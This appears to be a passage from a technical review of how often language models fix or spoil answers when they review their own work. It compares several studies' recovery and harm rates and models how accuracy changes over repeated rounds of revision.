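Three broad studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to disagree about whether review helps. In Zhang's study, review lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it. Stav and colleagues found that review raised their models' pooled score on every task they tried. Tie and colleagues concluded that it corrects wrong answers while spoiling few right ones. The recovery and harm rates account for much of the disagreement, and some of the rest comes from prompts and scoring rather than the models.

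### Twenty-nine open-weight models

Zhang tested 29 models, the largest with 123 billion parameters, on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause. Corr2Cause has 2,246 yes-or-no questions about whether a set of correlations logically supports a claim about cause and effect. Some models lack results for some tests, which leaves 82 combinations of model and test. Review lowered accuracy in 39 of them, raised it in 38 and left it unchanged in five.

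| Test | Models | Accuracy fell | Unchanged | Accuracy rose | Median change | Largest fall and rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 0 | 8 | −0.6 points | −60.9 and +1.7 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 2 | 16 | +0.1 points | −12.1 and +25.5 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 3 | 14 | +0.1 points | −41.2 and +27.6 |

Most of the accuracy losses after review on BoolQ were tiny. Accuracy changed by less than one point for 18 of the 28 models, and changes that small can easily be due to chance. Breaking even is also hard on this test because the models started with accuracies between 78% and 91%. To do so, they had to correct wrong answers at 3.5 to 10.6 times the rate at which they changed right answers to wrong ones.

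The largest drops in accuracy probably have little to do with judgement. Mistral's Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. A real change of judgement would mean it reversed at least two-thirds of its correct answers. It seems likelier that the scoring program couldn't parse many of its revised answers.

The GSM8K results are hard to interpret because 18 of the 28 models started below 50% accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B started at 40.9%, although Yang and colleagues measured 95.7% for the same model in 2024. Nine of the ten falls in accuracy came from models that started below 40%, where a fall should be least likely because there are few correct answers to change. Of the ten models that started above 50%, nine gained. These nine include all five models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning, which gained between 1.6 and 6.5 points. If a token limit cut their first attempts short, as it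 did for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, part of that gain may come from a second chance to finish.

On Corr2Cause, a model may be able to raise its accuracy without correcting any reasoning. Three different models scored exactly 84.77% before review, which is probably the score for answering "no" to every question. Only three of the 52 accuracies on this test are higher, and the highest is 85.3%. A model that starts lower can therefore raise its score by answering "no" more often. Zhang's review prompt may encourage this, since it tells the model to correct its answer if the premise doesn't justify it.

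The flip counts fit this suspicion. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B repaired 301 answers and spoiled 50, for a recovery rate of 40.1% and a harm rate of 3.3%. Although these rates are excellent, repairs make up 86% of its flips, about what one would expect if the model changed "yes" to "no" regardless of the question. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which repaired 213 answers and spoiled 49, the share is 81%. Counting each model's "yes" answers before and after review would settle whether this is happening.

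### Answers that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues chose tasks where they thought review was more likely to work. One was SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. They also used BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam. Across five models, review changed at most 2.1% of all SAT answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on the other tests.

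These are joint rates, which the table converts to recovery and harm rates, in that order. The "Gemini Pro" row combines two models because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the study and the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50%, 6% | 15%, 24% | 12%, 35% | 10%, 63% |
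| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74%, 0% | 14%, 24% | 20%, 38% | 12%, 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68%, <1% | 22%, 7% | 11%, 8% | 17%, 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58%, <1% | 24%, 25% | 27%, 23% | 19%, 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100%, 0% | 9%, <1% | 25%, 3% | 16%, 27% |

On SAT, the models corrected about half or more of their wrong answers and changed very few right answers to wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, all five models were more likely to lose a right answer than to correct a wrong one, yet all gained accuracy because they had so few right answers to lose. Haiku lost 17 of its 22 correct answers and still gained 2.5 points. Its initial accuracy of 11% is also lower than random guessing would achieve on questions with nine or fewer options. If the questions had that few options, changing answers at random would have helped too.

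Stav and colleagues attribute the low harm on SAT to how easily a model can check a solution. To test this, they had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the 23 kinds of task in BBEH on how easy answers are to check and how much reasoning the task needs. The average gain from review rose with both ratings, with rank correlations of 0.65 for checking and 0.54 for reasoning (1 would be a perfect match). Initial accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain, so it doesn't explain the pattern. But the ratings leave a lot unexplained. Review raised accuracy by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles (logic puzzles about who lives where and owns what) and lowered it by 2.1 on a geometry task with similar ratings for checking and reasoning.

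Differences between the prompts may also have contributed to the gains. For SAT, the review prompt tells the model to check the clauses one by one, while the first prompt only asks it to analyse the formula and find a solution. For the open BBEH questions, the first prompt asks for a short answer, while the last prompt asks for a new solution with reasoning. Some of the gains might have appeared without any review if the first prompt had asked for the same work.

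Tasks with no single right answer have no recovery or harm rate, but their revision rate can still reveal a problem. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate pick out target words. Haiku changed its clue 98.7% of the time on review, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high rate as a warning that the review prompt needs work. That seems sensible, although Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and its score rose from 1.198 to 1.289. Whether revision helps must depend partly on how good the replacement clues are.

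### Two correction methods on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Tie and colleagues measured both rates for two methods, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. With Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), the model writes questions to check its answer, answers them and then revises. CoVe repaired 40.8% of wrong answers overall and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. RARR repaired 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%, but it isn't intrinsic self-correction because it searches the web for evidence.

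They conclude from these figures that the methods correct errors effectively with few misjudgments. That conclusion seems too favorable to CoVe once we account for initial accuracy.

| Test | Claude's initial accuracy | Harm rate | Recovery rate needed to break even | Actual recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.3% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 31.6% |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 81.3% | 8.0% | 34.7% | 36.0% |
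| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 88.3% | 6.7% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

CoVe is well above the threshold on GPQA but only just above it on the other two, where these rates imply a gain of about 0.2 points. The calculation is rough because the pools of right and wrong answers seem to contain responses from several models, so Claude may sometimes have been correcting another model's work.

Averaged over the models in the study, CoVe raised GPQA accuracy from 18.6% to 37.4%, but this gain also needs scrutiny. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A starting score below that suggests that the first answers had a problem other than their reasoning.

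The choice of method made a large difference even on easy problems. On GSM8K, CoVe raised average accuracy by 5.8 points and RCI raised it by 0.5, while Reflexion without outside tools lowered it by 18.8.

### Models from late 2026

None of these studies includes the leading models released in the second half of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. There seem to be no published recovery and harm rates for them from a comparably broad test. Liu and Meng's experiments include GPT-5, but they test repeated rounds of revision. The closest substitutes are two narrow tests from November 2026.

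*SIRIS* (2026) tests whether a model can tell when an error in a simulation invalidates a recommendation based on it. Thirteen models made a choice and then reviewed it. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 new errors, which raised its judgement score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors, for a gain of one point. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol improved mainly by restoring sound recommendations they had first rejected. So even recent models can introduce nearly as many errors as they correct. Calculating flip rates from these counts would also require the numbers of choices that were initially right and wrong.

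*AhaPro* (2026) measured answer flips on rebus puzzles, in which pictures or symbols stand for a phrase, by comparing the answer a model first preferred with its final one. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong answers and abandoned 6 of 101 right ones, for a recovery rate of 22.8% and a harm rate of 5.9%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected only 3 of 99 wrong answers and had no net gain after the exclusion of one doubtful case in which two answers were close variants of each other. GPT-5.6 Sol had only 44 usable pairs.

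### Recovery plotted against harm

Results like these are easier to compare on a graph with the harm rate on the horizontal axis and the recovery rate on the vertical axis. Each combination of model, prompt and test is a point, and a model that never changes an answer sits at the origin. The break-even line starts at the origin and has a slope of A0 ÷ (1 − A0). Review raises accuracy at points above the line and lowers it at points below.

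The net gain is a point's height above the line multiplied by 1 − A0. Llama3-8B started at 71.0% accuracy on GSM8K, so its line has a slope of 2.45 and reaches 20.3% at the model's harm rate of 8.3%. The model's recovery rate of 44.9% is 24.6 points above the line, and multiplying that by 0.29 gives its net gain of 7.1 points.

A more accurate model has a steeper break-even line. Random answer changes fall on another line, which rises at 45 degrees for yes-or-no questions and less steeply for questions with more options.

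In 2024, Yang and colleagues measured how often 11 models changed correct answers to wrong ones (the harm rate) and wrong answers to correct ones (the recovery rate). On BoolQ, both rates were close to zero for Deepseek-7B, while Zhipu's GLM4-9B had a harm rate of 22.9% and a recovery rate of 45.5%. They call the first kind of model "conservative" and the second "liberal". Models from the same family tended to behave alike. On GSM8K, the two Llama3 models corrected 44.9% and 48.1% of their errors, while the two Qwen2.5 models corrected 14.5% and 7.5% and changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. Yang and colleagues suspect that pre-training data explains this pattern, but they didn't test this.

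### Moving along a curve or to a better one

Changing the prompt can change the same model's flip rates. Yang and colleagues had Llama3-8B review its answers under three prompts. One repeated the question, one encouraged confidence in the existing answer, and one told the model to look for errors. The net changes in the table assume the same initial accuracy for all three prompts.

| Test and prompt | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Net change |
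|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, confidence | 32.9% | 6.5% | +4.9 points |
| GSM8K, question repeated | 44.9% | 8.3% | +7.1 points |
| GSM8K, critique | 47.9% | 22.3% | −1.9 points |
| MMLU, confidence | 2.0% | 1.0% | +0.1 points |
| MMLU, question repeated | 13.1% | 5.1% | +1.8 points |
| MMLU, critique | 36.0% | 28.9% | −4.4 points |
| BoolQ, confidence | 8.9% | 3.9% | +0.9 points |
| BoolQ, question repeated | 29.8% | 14.0% | +2.5 points |
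| BoolQ, critique | 62.3% | 45.4% | −4.8 points |

Recovery and harm rise together on every test. When recovery is plotted against harm, the three results for each test lie roughly along a curve that climbs steeply at first and then flattens. A prompt that makes the model more willing to change its answers moves it further along this curve, and the first changes are mostly good ones. On GSM8K, going from the confidence prompt to the repeated question raised recovery by 12 points and harm by 1.8. Going from the repeated question to the critique prompt raised recovery by only 3 more points and harm by another 14.

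Changing more answers raises accuracy as long as the curve is steeper than the break-even line, so accuracy is highest where the two slopes are equal. The break-even line gets steeper as initial accuracy rises, so a more accurate model should change fewer answers, even if its curve is the same.

Worked examples had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues put four in the prompt and varied how many showed a right answer being kept and how many showed a wrong answer being corrected. With more examples of right answers being kept, the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but also corrected fewer wrong answers. With two of each kind, it behaved much as it did with no examples.

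A model can improve one rate without worsening the other if it gets better at identifying which answers to change or at finding the right replacement, which puts it on a higher curve on the graph. Yang and colleagues tried to achieve this by training an older model, Llama2-7B, on questions that came with an answer already attached. When all the attached answers were right, the model learned to keep almost every answer, with harm and recovery rates of 0.9% and 1.0% on BoolQ. When they were all wrong, it learned to reverse almost every answer, with rates of 98.7% and 98.9%, and accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%. Both models sit on the line for random changes, at opposite ends.

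A mixture of the two kinds of example worked much better. Compared with ordinary training on questions and answers, it cut the harm rate on BoolQ from 24.2% to 16.3% and raised the recovery rate from 42.8% to 57.8%. After training on the mixture, the model's accuracy rose from 62.4% before review to 74.0% after it. On MMLU, the mixture lowered both rates, so part of the drop in harm there came from a general tendency to change answers less often.

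*BiVerify* (2026) reports results for a method that checks solutions to mathematics problems both forward and backward. The method repaired 261 answers and spoiled 22, while checking only forward repaired 210 and also spoiled 22.

### Five instructions, with the same first answers

Zhang ran a larger prompt experiment on BoolQ with 11 models and five instructions. The neutral instruction asked the model to double-check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others, "stay" and "hard-stay", urged the model more strongly to keep its answer. The last two, "switch" and "hard-switch", urged it to change its answer if its reasoning had any plausible weakness.

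Each model reviewed the same set of first answers under all five instructions, so it has a single initial accuracy and a single break-even line. Differences between instructions can't be due to one of them starting with mistakes that were easier to fix.

All five prompts lowered accuracy on average, the neutral one least. Stronger instructions to switch added more harmful flips than helpful ones, as expected from the flattening curve. The models were already accurate on BoolQ, so their break-even lines were steep and there was little to gain from changing more answers.

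The results for the "stay" instructions are harder to explain. The neutral instruction brought the loss closest to zero, even though the strongest "stay" instruction should have, since a model that never changes an answer loses nothing. The difference may be chance, because the neutral instruction was already cautious despite its name, and Zhang gives no uncertainty intervals for the averages. Or the wording may affect more than the model's willingness to change its answers.

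Zhang also compared the probability Qwen2.5-7B assigned to the correct answer before and after review. It often fell, so reconsidering a question can lower the probability a model assigns to the correct answer even when its answer doesn't change.

### What the rates belong to

Llama3-8B has no single harm rate, because the rate also depends on the prompt, the task and the scoring rule. On MMLU, a change of wording multiplied it by five or more. Reitich's experiments show how much the rate can vary when only one of these factors changes.

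When Llama 3.2 revised its 357 working Python programs, it broke 28 of them. When it also saw material that a Mistral model had written to help, it broke 100, which raised the harm rate from 7.8% to 28.0%. The tasks, programs, core instruction and tests were the same in both conditions. Of the broken programs, 83 failed only with the help and 11 only without it, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The help may have been useful for programs that didn't work, but Reitich tested only ones that did. Because the material came from another model, this was not purely intrinsic self-correction, but the result is a warning about any prompt that gives a model something extra to read.

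The order in which candidate answers are listed can also change how often a model keeps the original. Reitich had Qwen 2.5 choose among four answers from Llama 3.2 on 200 GSM8K questions. When Llama's original answer was listed first, Qwen picked it 79% of the time. When Reitich shuffled the list without changing the instruction, Qwen picked the original only 28% of the time, largely because it still favoured whichever answer came first. Recovery rose from 25.5% to 34.9%, and harm rose from 1.7% to 8.4%. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points, or five questions, which could be due to chance. Shuffling helped when the original was wrong and the list contained a right answer, but hurt when the alternatives were no better than the original.

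Rates also depend on the mix of questions, so a pooled rate can mislead. Reitich's arithmetic predictions were accurate for a similar mix of problems but poor for a different one. The pooled rates overestimated accuracy at some depths of nesting and underestimated it at others, and these errors cancelled out in an even mix. With all the weight on the worst-predicted depth, the error averaged 14.1 points. Using separate rates for each depth reduced it to 9.9 points, which is still large.

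Measured rates can still guide a decision when nothing important changes. Reitich's method, applied to two batches of problems, predicted that showing Mistral's solutions to Llama 3.2 would lower accuracy at every depth. It did so on a third batch, where average accuracy fell from 84.9% to 64.9%. Following the prediction and skipping this step would have avoided the 20-point loss.

The scoring rule can make review appear to have an effect even when no readable answer changes. *The Calibration Floor* reports a test in which Hy3, a large model, gained 8 points on 200 GSM8K questions after review. The program could read the answers from both before and after review on 72% of the questions, and none of those answers changed. The whole gain came from answers becoming readable.

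### Why the studies disagree

Two of the studies report opposite results for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. Yang and colleagues found that it gained 2.1 points, while Zhang found that it lost 8.5. Something other than the model or the test must explain the difference.

The model's initial accuracy, 58.8% in the earlier study and 80.8% in the later one, explains part of the difference. With the earlier recovery and harm rates (13.8% and 6.1%) but the later initial accuracy, the model would have lost 2.3 points, so initial accuracy accounts for about 4 of the 11 points between the two results. The other 6 or so come from different recovery and harm rates. The gap in initial accuracy must come from how the researchers asked the questions, sampled the answers and scored them, so the whole conflict is about procedure. Oddly, the larger loss came with Zhang's more cautious default prompt, which tells the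 model not to change its answer unless the question contradicts it, while Yang and colleagues simply asked again.

Most of the variation in Stav and colleagues' results is explained by the task. Harm rates ranged from 0% to 6% on SAT and from 27% to 77% on Humanity's Last Exam. Their claim that review works better on some tasks is well supported for SAT but less so for Humanity's Last Exam, where accuracy rose mainly because the models had so few correct answers to lose.

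Model strength is the weakest of the three explanations, though it has some support. Gemini Pro had the lowest or joint-lowest harm rate on all four tests, and in Zhang's BoolQ runs, six of the seven models with at least 70 billion parameters changed by about a point or less. The exception was Devstral. But models of similar strength can differ widely. On multiple-choice BBEH questions, DeepSeek V3.1 started at 39% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at 42%. Flash Lite changed 23% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 8% for DeepSeek, but it also corrected more than twice as large a share of its wrong answers. This looks more like a difference in willingness to change answers than in skill.

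The most consistent finding is that prompts that encourage change raise both rates. It appears in Yang and colleagues' experiment, in Zhang's, and in the 2024 GPT-3.5 results with three review prompts. In each case, the prompt that pushed hardest for change did worse than a milder one. This could explain why early studies that told models to find problems with their answers reached such pessimistic conclusions. It can't explain the gains on SAT problems, where the review prompt also told the model to be strict and skeptical. On those problems, the model could check a suspected error against the clauses before changing its answer.

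## Flip rates over repeated rounds of revision

An experimenter can repeat the review over many rounds, giving the model its revised answer each time. If the recovery rate (c) and harm rate (h) are the same in every round, measurements from one round are enough to predict accuracy in all later rounds. Such predictions have matched measured accuracy fairly closely, but they can be badly wrong about what happens to individual answers.

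### Where constant rates lead

The simplest model puts every answer in one of two states, right or wrong. In each round, a right answer becomes wrong with probability h, and a wrong answer becomes right with probability c. If A(t) is the accuracy after t rounds, the next round gives

A(t + 1) = A(t) × (1 − h) + (1 − A(t)) × c

This is the formula for revised accuracy after a single review, applied over and over. Accuracy stops changing when helpful and harmful flips are equal in number, which means (1 − A) × c = A × h. Solving for A gives the limit:

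L = c ÷ (c + h)

At the limit, another round changes nothing, so L = L × (1 − h) + (1 − L) × c. Subtracting this from the first equation leaves

A(t + 1) − L = (1 − h − c) × (A(t) − L)

Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − h − c. After t rounds, accuracy is therefore

A(t) = L + (1 − h − c)^t × (A0 − L)

The break-even condition for a single review, c > h × A0 ÷ (1 − A0), rearranges to A0 < c ÷ (c + h). So a single review raises accuracy exactly when the model's initial accuracy is below its limit.

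The table applies the formula to two models from the 2024 study *Confidence v.s. Critique*, using their GSM8K rates. The study measured only the first round, so the later rows are calculated.

| | Llama3-8B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate (h) | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Recovery rate (c) | 44.9% | 23.9% |
| Limit, c ÷ (c + h) | 84.4% | 88.2% |
| Distance multiplied each round by | 0.468 | 0.729 |
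| Initial accuracy | 71.0% | 93.6% |
| After 1 round | 78.1% | 92.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 81.5% | 91.1% |
| After 3 rounds | 83.0% | 90.3% |
| After 5 rounds | 84.1% | 89.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo has a higher accuracy limit than Llama3-8B, but its accuracy falls with revision because it starts above that limit. Llama3-8B makes more than half of its total gain in the first round and about three-quarters in the first two, so there is little reason to run a fifth round.

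Answers keep changing even after accuracy has settled. At its limiting accuracy, Llama3-8B would answer about 844 of 1,000 questions correctly. Each further round would make 70 of those answers wrong and correct 70 others, so which questions the model got right would depend on when the experimenter stopped.

### How well the predictions fit

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this model and tested it on eight language models and eight benchmarks. They measured initial accuracy and the two rates from one round, used them to predict an accuracy curve, and compared it with the accuracy measured over five rounds of review. In each round they asked the question again, showing the model only its latest answer. The predicted curves lie close to the measured ones, and accuracy approaches the limit without passing it.

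The evidence is good but incomplete. Yang and colleagues show the fit in graphs but don't quantify the errors. They also tested only some of the 64 combinations of model and benchmark, mainly Llama3-8B and GLM4-9B on a range of benchmarks and all eight models on BoolQ.

The mathematical model implies that final accuracy doesn't depend on initial accuracy. In a further test, Llama3-8B reviewed prepared answers with initial accuracy set anywhere from 0% to 100%, and it ended at about the same accuracy each time. A language model given only correct answers would eventually change enough of them to wrong ones that it did no better than one given only wrong answers.

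A simulated oracle makes the harm rate zero and the accuracy limit 100%, and accuracy rose towards 100% as predicted when one was used. The prompt "Are you sure?" moved the limit below Llama3-8B's starting accuracy on GSM8K, so its accuracy fell.

Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", because accuracy can't pass a limit that was not very high in their experiments. This conclusion seems too strong. The limit depends on the model, prompt and task, and it can be high. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed no correct answers to wrong ones on Stav and colleagues' SAT puzzles, which puts its limit there at 100%.

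They also suggest trying several prompts and choosing the one with the highest limit. This is good advice only for someone who plans many rounds. In the 2024 prompt experiment on BoolQ, Llama3-8B's rates give a limit of 69.5% with the confidence prompt, slightly above the 68.0% for repeating the question. But the confidence prompt closes 13% of the remaining distance to its limit each round, compared with 44% for the repeated question. By the formula, it would take about a dozen rounds to overtake the repeated question.

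### The half-percent threshold

In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), also circulated as *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help* (2026), Liu and Meng use the same two-state model to decide whether a system should keep revising. They define the error correction rate and error introduction rate separately for each round, and give the model only the question and its previous response. They use the break-even condition as a stopping rule, so the system continues only while the ratio of the correction rate to the introduction rate exceeds A ÷ (1 − A), where A is current accuracy.

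Liu and Meng tested seven models on GSM8K, on the competition problems of MATH, and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points of accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 and four others lost accuracy, which brings the total to eight models rather than seven. Liu and Meng report that a harm rate of about 0.5% cleanly separated the models that improved or stayed level from those that got worse.

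The boundary may be real for these models on these tests, but the break-even condition shows that it can't be a general constant. The highest harm rate a model can have without losing accuracy is c × (1 − A0) ÷ A0:

| Recovery rate | A0 = 75% | A0 = 90% | A0 = 95% | A0 = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.53% | 0.10% |
| 30% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.30% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.51% |

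A harm-rate threshold near 0.5% is expected for a model that answers 95% of questions correctly and repairs a tenth of its errors. The threshold can be too strict, since Llama3-8B gained 7.1 points on GSM8K with a harm rate 16 times as high. It can also be too lenient, since a model at 99% accuracy that repairs 10% of its errors and spoils 0.4% of its correct answers meets the threshold but loses 0.3 points per round.

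Liu and Meng then tried to lower the harm rate with a prompt that has the model verify its answer first. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut the harm rate from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. The prompt made almost no difference to models that were already below the 0.5% threshold. This is evidence that wording can prevent harm, but it doesn't support 0.5% in particular, because a drop from 2% to 0% would fit any threshold between the two.

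A 2% harm rate can lower GPT-4o-mini's score by at most 2 points in one round. If 2% is the rate per round, the model's 6.2-point loss must have built up over several rounds, with few repairs to offset it. A harm rate that looks negligible in a single review can therefore matter a good deal to an agent that reviews its work repeatedly.

Removing the harm left GPT-4o-mini with almost no gain because it was correcting very few of its errors. Liu and Meng conclude that a prompt can stop the harm, but that real gains need a higher recovery rate, which probably requires training. The claim about stopping harm fits their results. The need for training is less certain because other studies have raised recovery by changing the prompt, though this usually increased harm too.

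### Right accuracy, wrong histories

The two-state model can fit accuracy well even when answers don't behave as it assumes. The earlier example was a language model that always gets half of the questions right and has an even chance on the others, with a recovery rate of 50% and a harm rate of 16.7%. For these rates, the two-state model correctly predicts that accuracy will stay at 50 ÷ (50 + 16.7), or 75%.

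Under the two-state model, 77.8% of the answers that were right at the start are right after two rounds. Of the initially right answers, 69.4% stay right in both rounds (0.833 × 0.833) and 8.3% are spoiled and then repaired (0.167 × 0.5). The true figure is higher, at about 83.3%. Of 1,000 questions, the language model gets 750 right at the start, including 500 that it always gets right and 250 that it gets right by a lucky coin toss. After two rounds, it still has all of the 500 right and about half of the 250, or about 625 of the original 750.

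The two-state model is inaccurate because it doesn't account for earlier rounds. An answer that has been right twice in a row probably belongs to a question the language model always gets right, and has a 10% chance of being wrong in the next round. An answer that has just changed from wrong to right must belong to a question the language model gets right half the time at random, so it has a 50% chance of being wrong in the next round. The two-state model gives 16.7% in both cases.

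Yang and colleagues checked that Llama3-8B's two rates stayed nearly constant over the rounds. But the rates are perfectly constant in the coin-toss example too, so this check can't detect the problem. The test with different starting accuracies can't detect it either, because if every question had its own recovery and harm rates, repeated review would still lead to the same final accuracy from any starting point.

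Differences between questions can also make the accuracy prediction wrong. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. In each round, it has a 50% chance of correcting each of 250 errors and no chance of correcting the other 250. The first round corrects 125 of the 500 errors, a recovery rate of 25%, and the harm rate is zero, so the predicted limit is 100%, but accuracy can't exceed 75%. The recovery rate falls to 16.7% in the second round because only 125 of the 375 remaining errors can be corrected.

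A similar pattern seems to occur when models repair computer programs. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a 2026 study of GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that a failing program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. Of the programs that never recovered, between 38% and 49% stayed the same for ten attempts, depending on how much of the history the model saw. If every wrong answer had a 10% chance of repair in each round, only about a third would still be wrong after ten rounds. These models received feedback between attempts, so their rates don't apply to intrinsic self-correction, but review without feedback is unlikely to make the hopeless cases easier.

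*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) reports a similar stall in self-guided repair with GPT-5.3 Codex, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. The models made most of their successful repairs in the first two passes. After that, they returned to the same places in the code and made similar changes, and more reasoning didn't help. These repeated changes are better evidence than the early gains that the remaining errors were of a different kind, because Llama3-8B's predicted gains also come early when the rates are constant.

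Reitich tested directly whether the rates from two successive steps can be multiplied to give the rates for the whole sequence. Mistral solved 600 problems and solved them again after reading Llama 3.2's solutions. Qwen 2.5 then checked Mistral's answers and replaced those it judged wrong. Reitich measured how often answers that started right or wrong ended right or wrong, and compared these rates with the ones calculated from the two separate steps. The average gap in three batches of problems ranged from 0.023 to 0.059. The largest gap in a single probability, within one group of problems, was 0.131.

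Within a batch, the calculation also reproduced final accuracy almost exactly, but Reitich points out that it has to, because both numbers come from the same counts. When Reitich predicted a batch using step rates from the other two, the average gap rose to between 0.10 and 0.17, or between 0.02 and 0.03 when he weighted initially right and initially wrong answers by their numbers. In one batch, pooled rates overestimated final accuracy on pairs of linear equations by 12.1 points, and separate rates for each type of problem reduced the error to 1.7 points. Three different models took part, so this isn't a test of repeated self-correction, but the same comparison would work for any two rounds of review.

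### Answers that go back and forth

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) borrows two terms from control engineering to describe unstable revision. An answer oscillates when it changes and then returns to what it was two rounds earlier, as when the LEMMA-trained model went from 165 passes to 330 and back to 165. The oscillation rate is the share of questions on which the answer oscillates at least once.

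Wu and colleagues measure their second term, overshoot, without checking whether the answer was correct. They describe it as a correction that degrades correct content, which makes it easy to confuse with over-correction. Their system gives each answer an error score from 0 to 1, based on agreement among five fresh solutions, the model's stated confidence, and a check that each step follows from the one before. A round counts as overshoot if this score rises by more than 0.1. A round can therefore turn a right answer wrong without counting as overshoot, or count as overshoot because a wrong answer became less convincing.

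On 440 reasoning tasks, with up to three rounds of review, GPT-4 overshot on 22.7% and oscillated on 14.5% when the prompt only asked it to reconsider. With the CyberCorrect system, the rates were 8.2% and 3.6%. Part of the improvement in overshoot is built in, because the system discards any revision that raises the score by more than 0.1, which is what counts as overshoot. Final accuracy is a fairer comparison, and it was also higher with CyberCorrect, at 79.8% against 61.2%. But the system generates five fresh solutions to score an answer, and a majority vote over five solutions reached 67.5% without any review.

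Oscillation rates need to be compared with a baseline of fresh answers, just as single-round flip rates do. If the coin-toss model answered yes-or-no questions four times each, its answers would oscillate on 18.8% of them without any review. GPT-4's 14.5% oscillation rate could therefore come at least partly from ordinary randomness.

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) held ten-round conversations about 3,270 BoolQ questions, using the prompt "Are you sure? Think and answer again." GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. Choosing each answer at random would produce that many changes on only about 17% of them, so randomness can't explain the result. The prompt must often have caused GPT-3.5 to switch.

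The result is also hard to reconcile with constant rates. In a single round with this prompt, GPT-3.5 changed about 39% of its answers, calculated from its accuracy and harm rate. Over ten rounds, it changed its answer at least seven times on 81.3% of questions, which means an average of at least 5.7 changes per question, or 57% per round. The model evidently switched more often as the conversation went on. One likely reason is that the conversation included its earlier answers and the repeated doubts about them, whereas the prompts in the experiments behind the two-state model included only the latest answer.

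In these conversations, self-review is also hard to separate from a response to a user's objection. Zhang and colleagues examined Llama-3-8B's internal preference for the right or wrong answer, layer by layer, and found that "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." had very similar effects. The changes of answer may therefore reflect how models respond to doubt more than how they check their work.

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) repeatedly asked models to fix bugs in programs without telling them whether there were any. The models consistently claimed to find bugs in working programs, and often added and removed the same changes indefinitely. They also broke correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. If those rates stayed constant, c would be smaller than h and the limit would be below 50%, however many of the first programs were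 correct.

Oscillation usually doesn't show up in accuracy, because some answers are turning right while others are turning wrong. It does show up when a model reverses most of its answers each round, so that c and h add up to more than 100%. The factor 1 − h − c is then negative, and accuracy alternates between above and below its limit. The Llama2-7B model that learned in 2024 to reverse almost every BoolQ answer went from 58.8% to 41.5% in one round. With the same rates, a second round would bring it back to 58.4% and a third would take it down to 41.9%. An experimenter who compared only the starting accuracy with the accuracy after two rounds would think that review had almost no effect.

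### What to record in each round

Reitich recommends logging paired outcomes at every step of a process. For repeated self-correction, the log needs an entry for each question in each round. Besides the identifier, the two answers and their marks, each entry should contain:

- the round number
- any earlier answers the model could see
- the prompt, temperature and token limit
- whether the review stopped there, and why

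The reason for stopping matters because it can determine which questions remain in later rounds. If a model stops revising an answer once its confidence is high, later rounds will include only the questions with low-confidence answers, and the flip rate can change even if the model's behaviour on each question doesn't.

With this log, an experimenter can calculate c and h for each round and check whether they drift. Comparing the harm rate for answers that have always been right with the rate for recently repaired ones would expose the problem in the coin-toss example. The full sequence also lets the experimenter avoid comparing one study's recovery rate per round with another's from the first answer to the last. If Llama3-8B's per-round rates on GSM8K stayed constant at 44.9% for recovery and 8.3% for harm, the overall rates from the initial answer to the fifth revision would be 82.5% and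 15.3%.

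## Credit for leaving a correct answer alone

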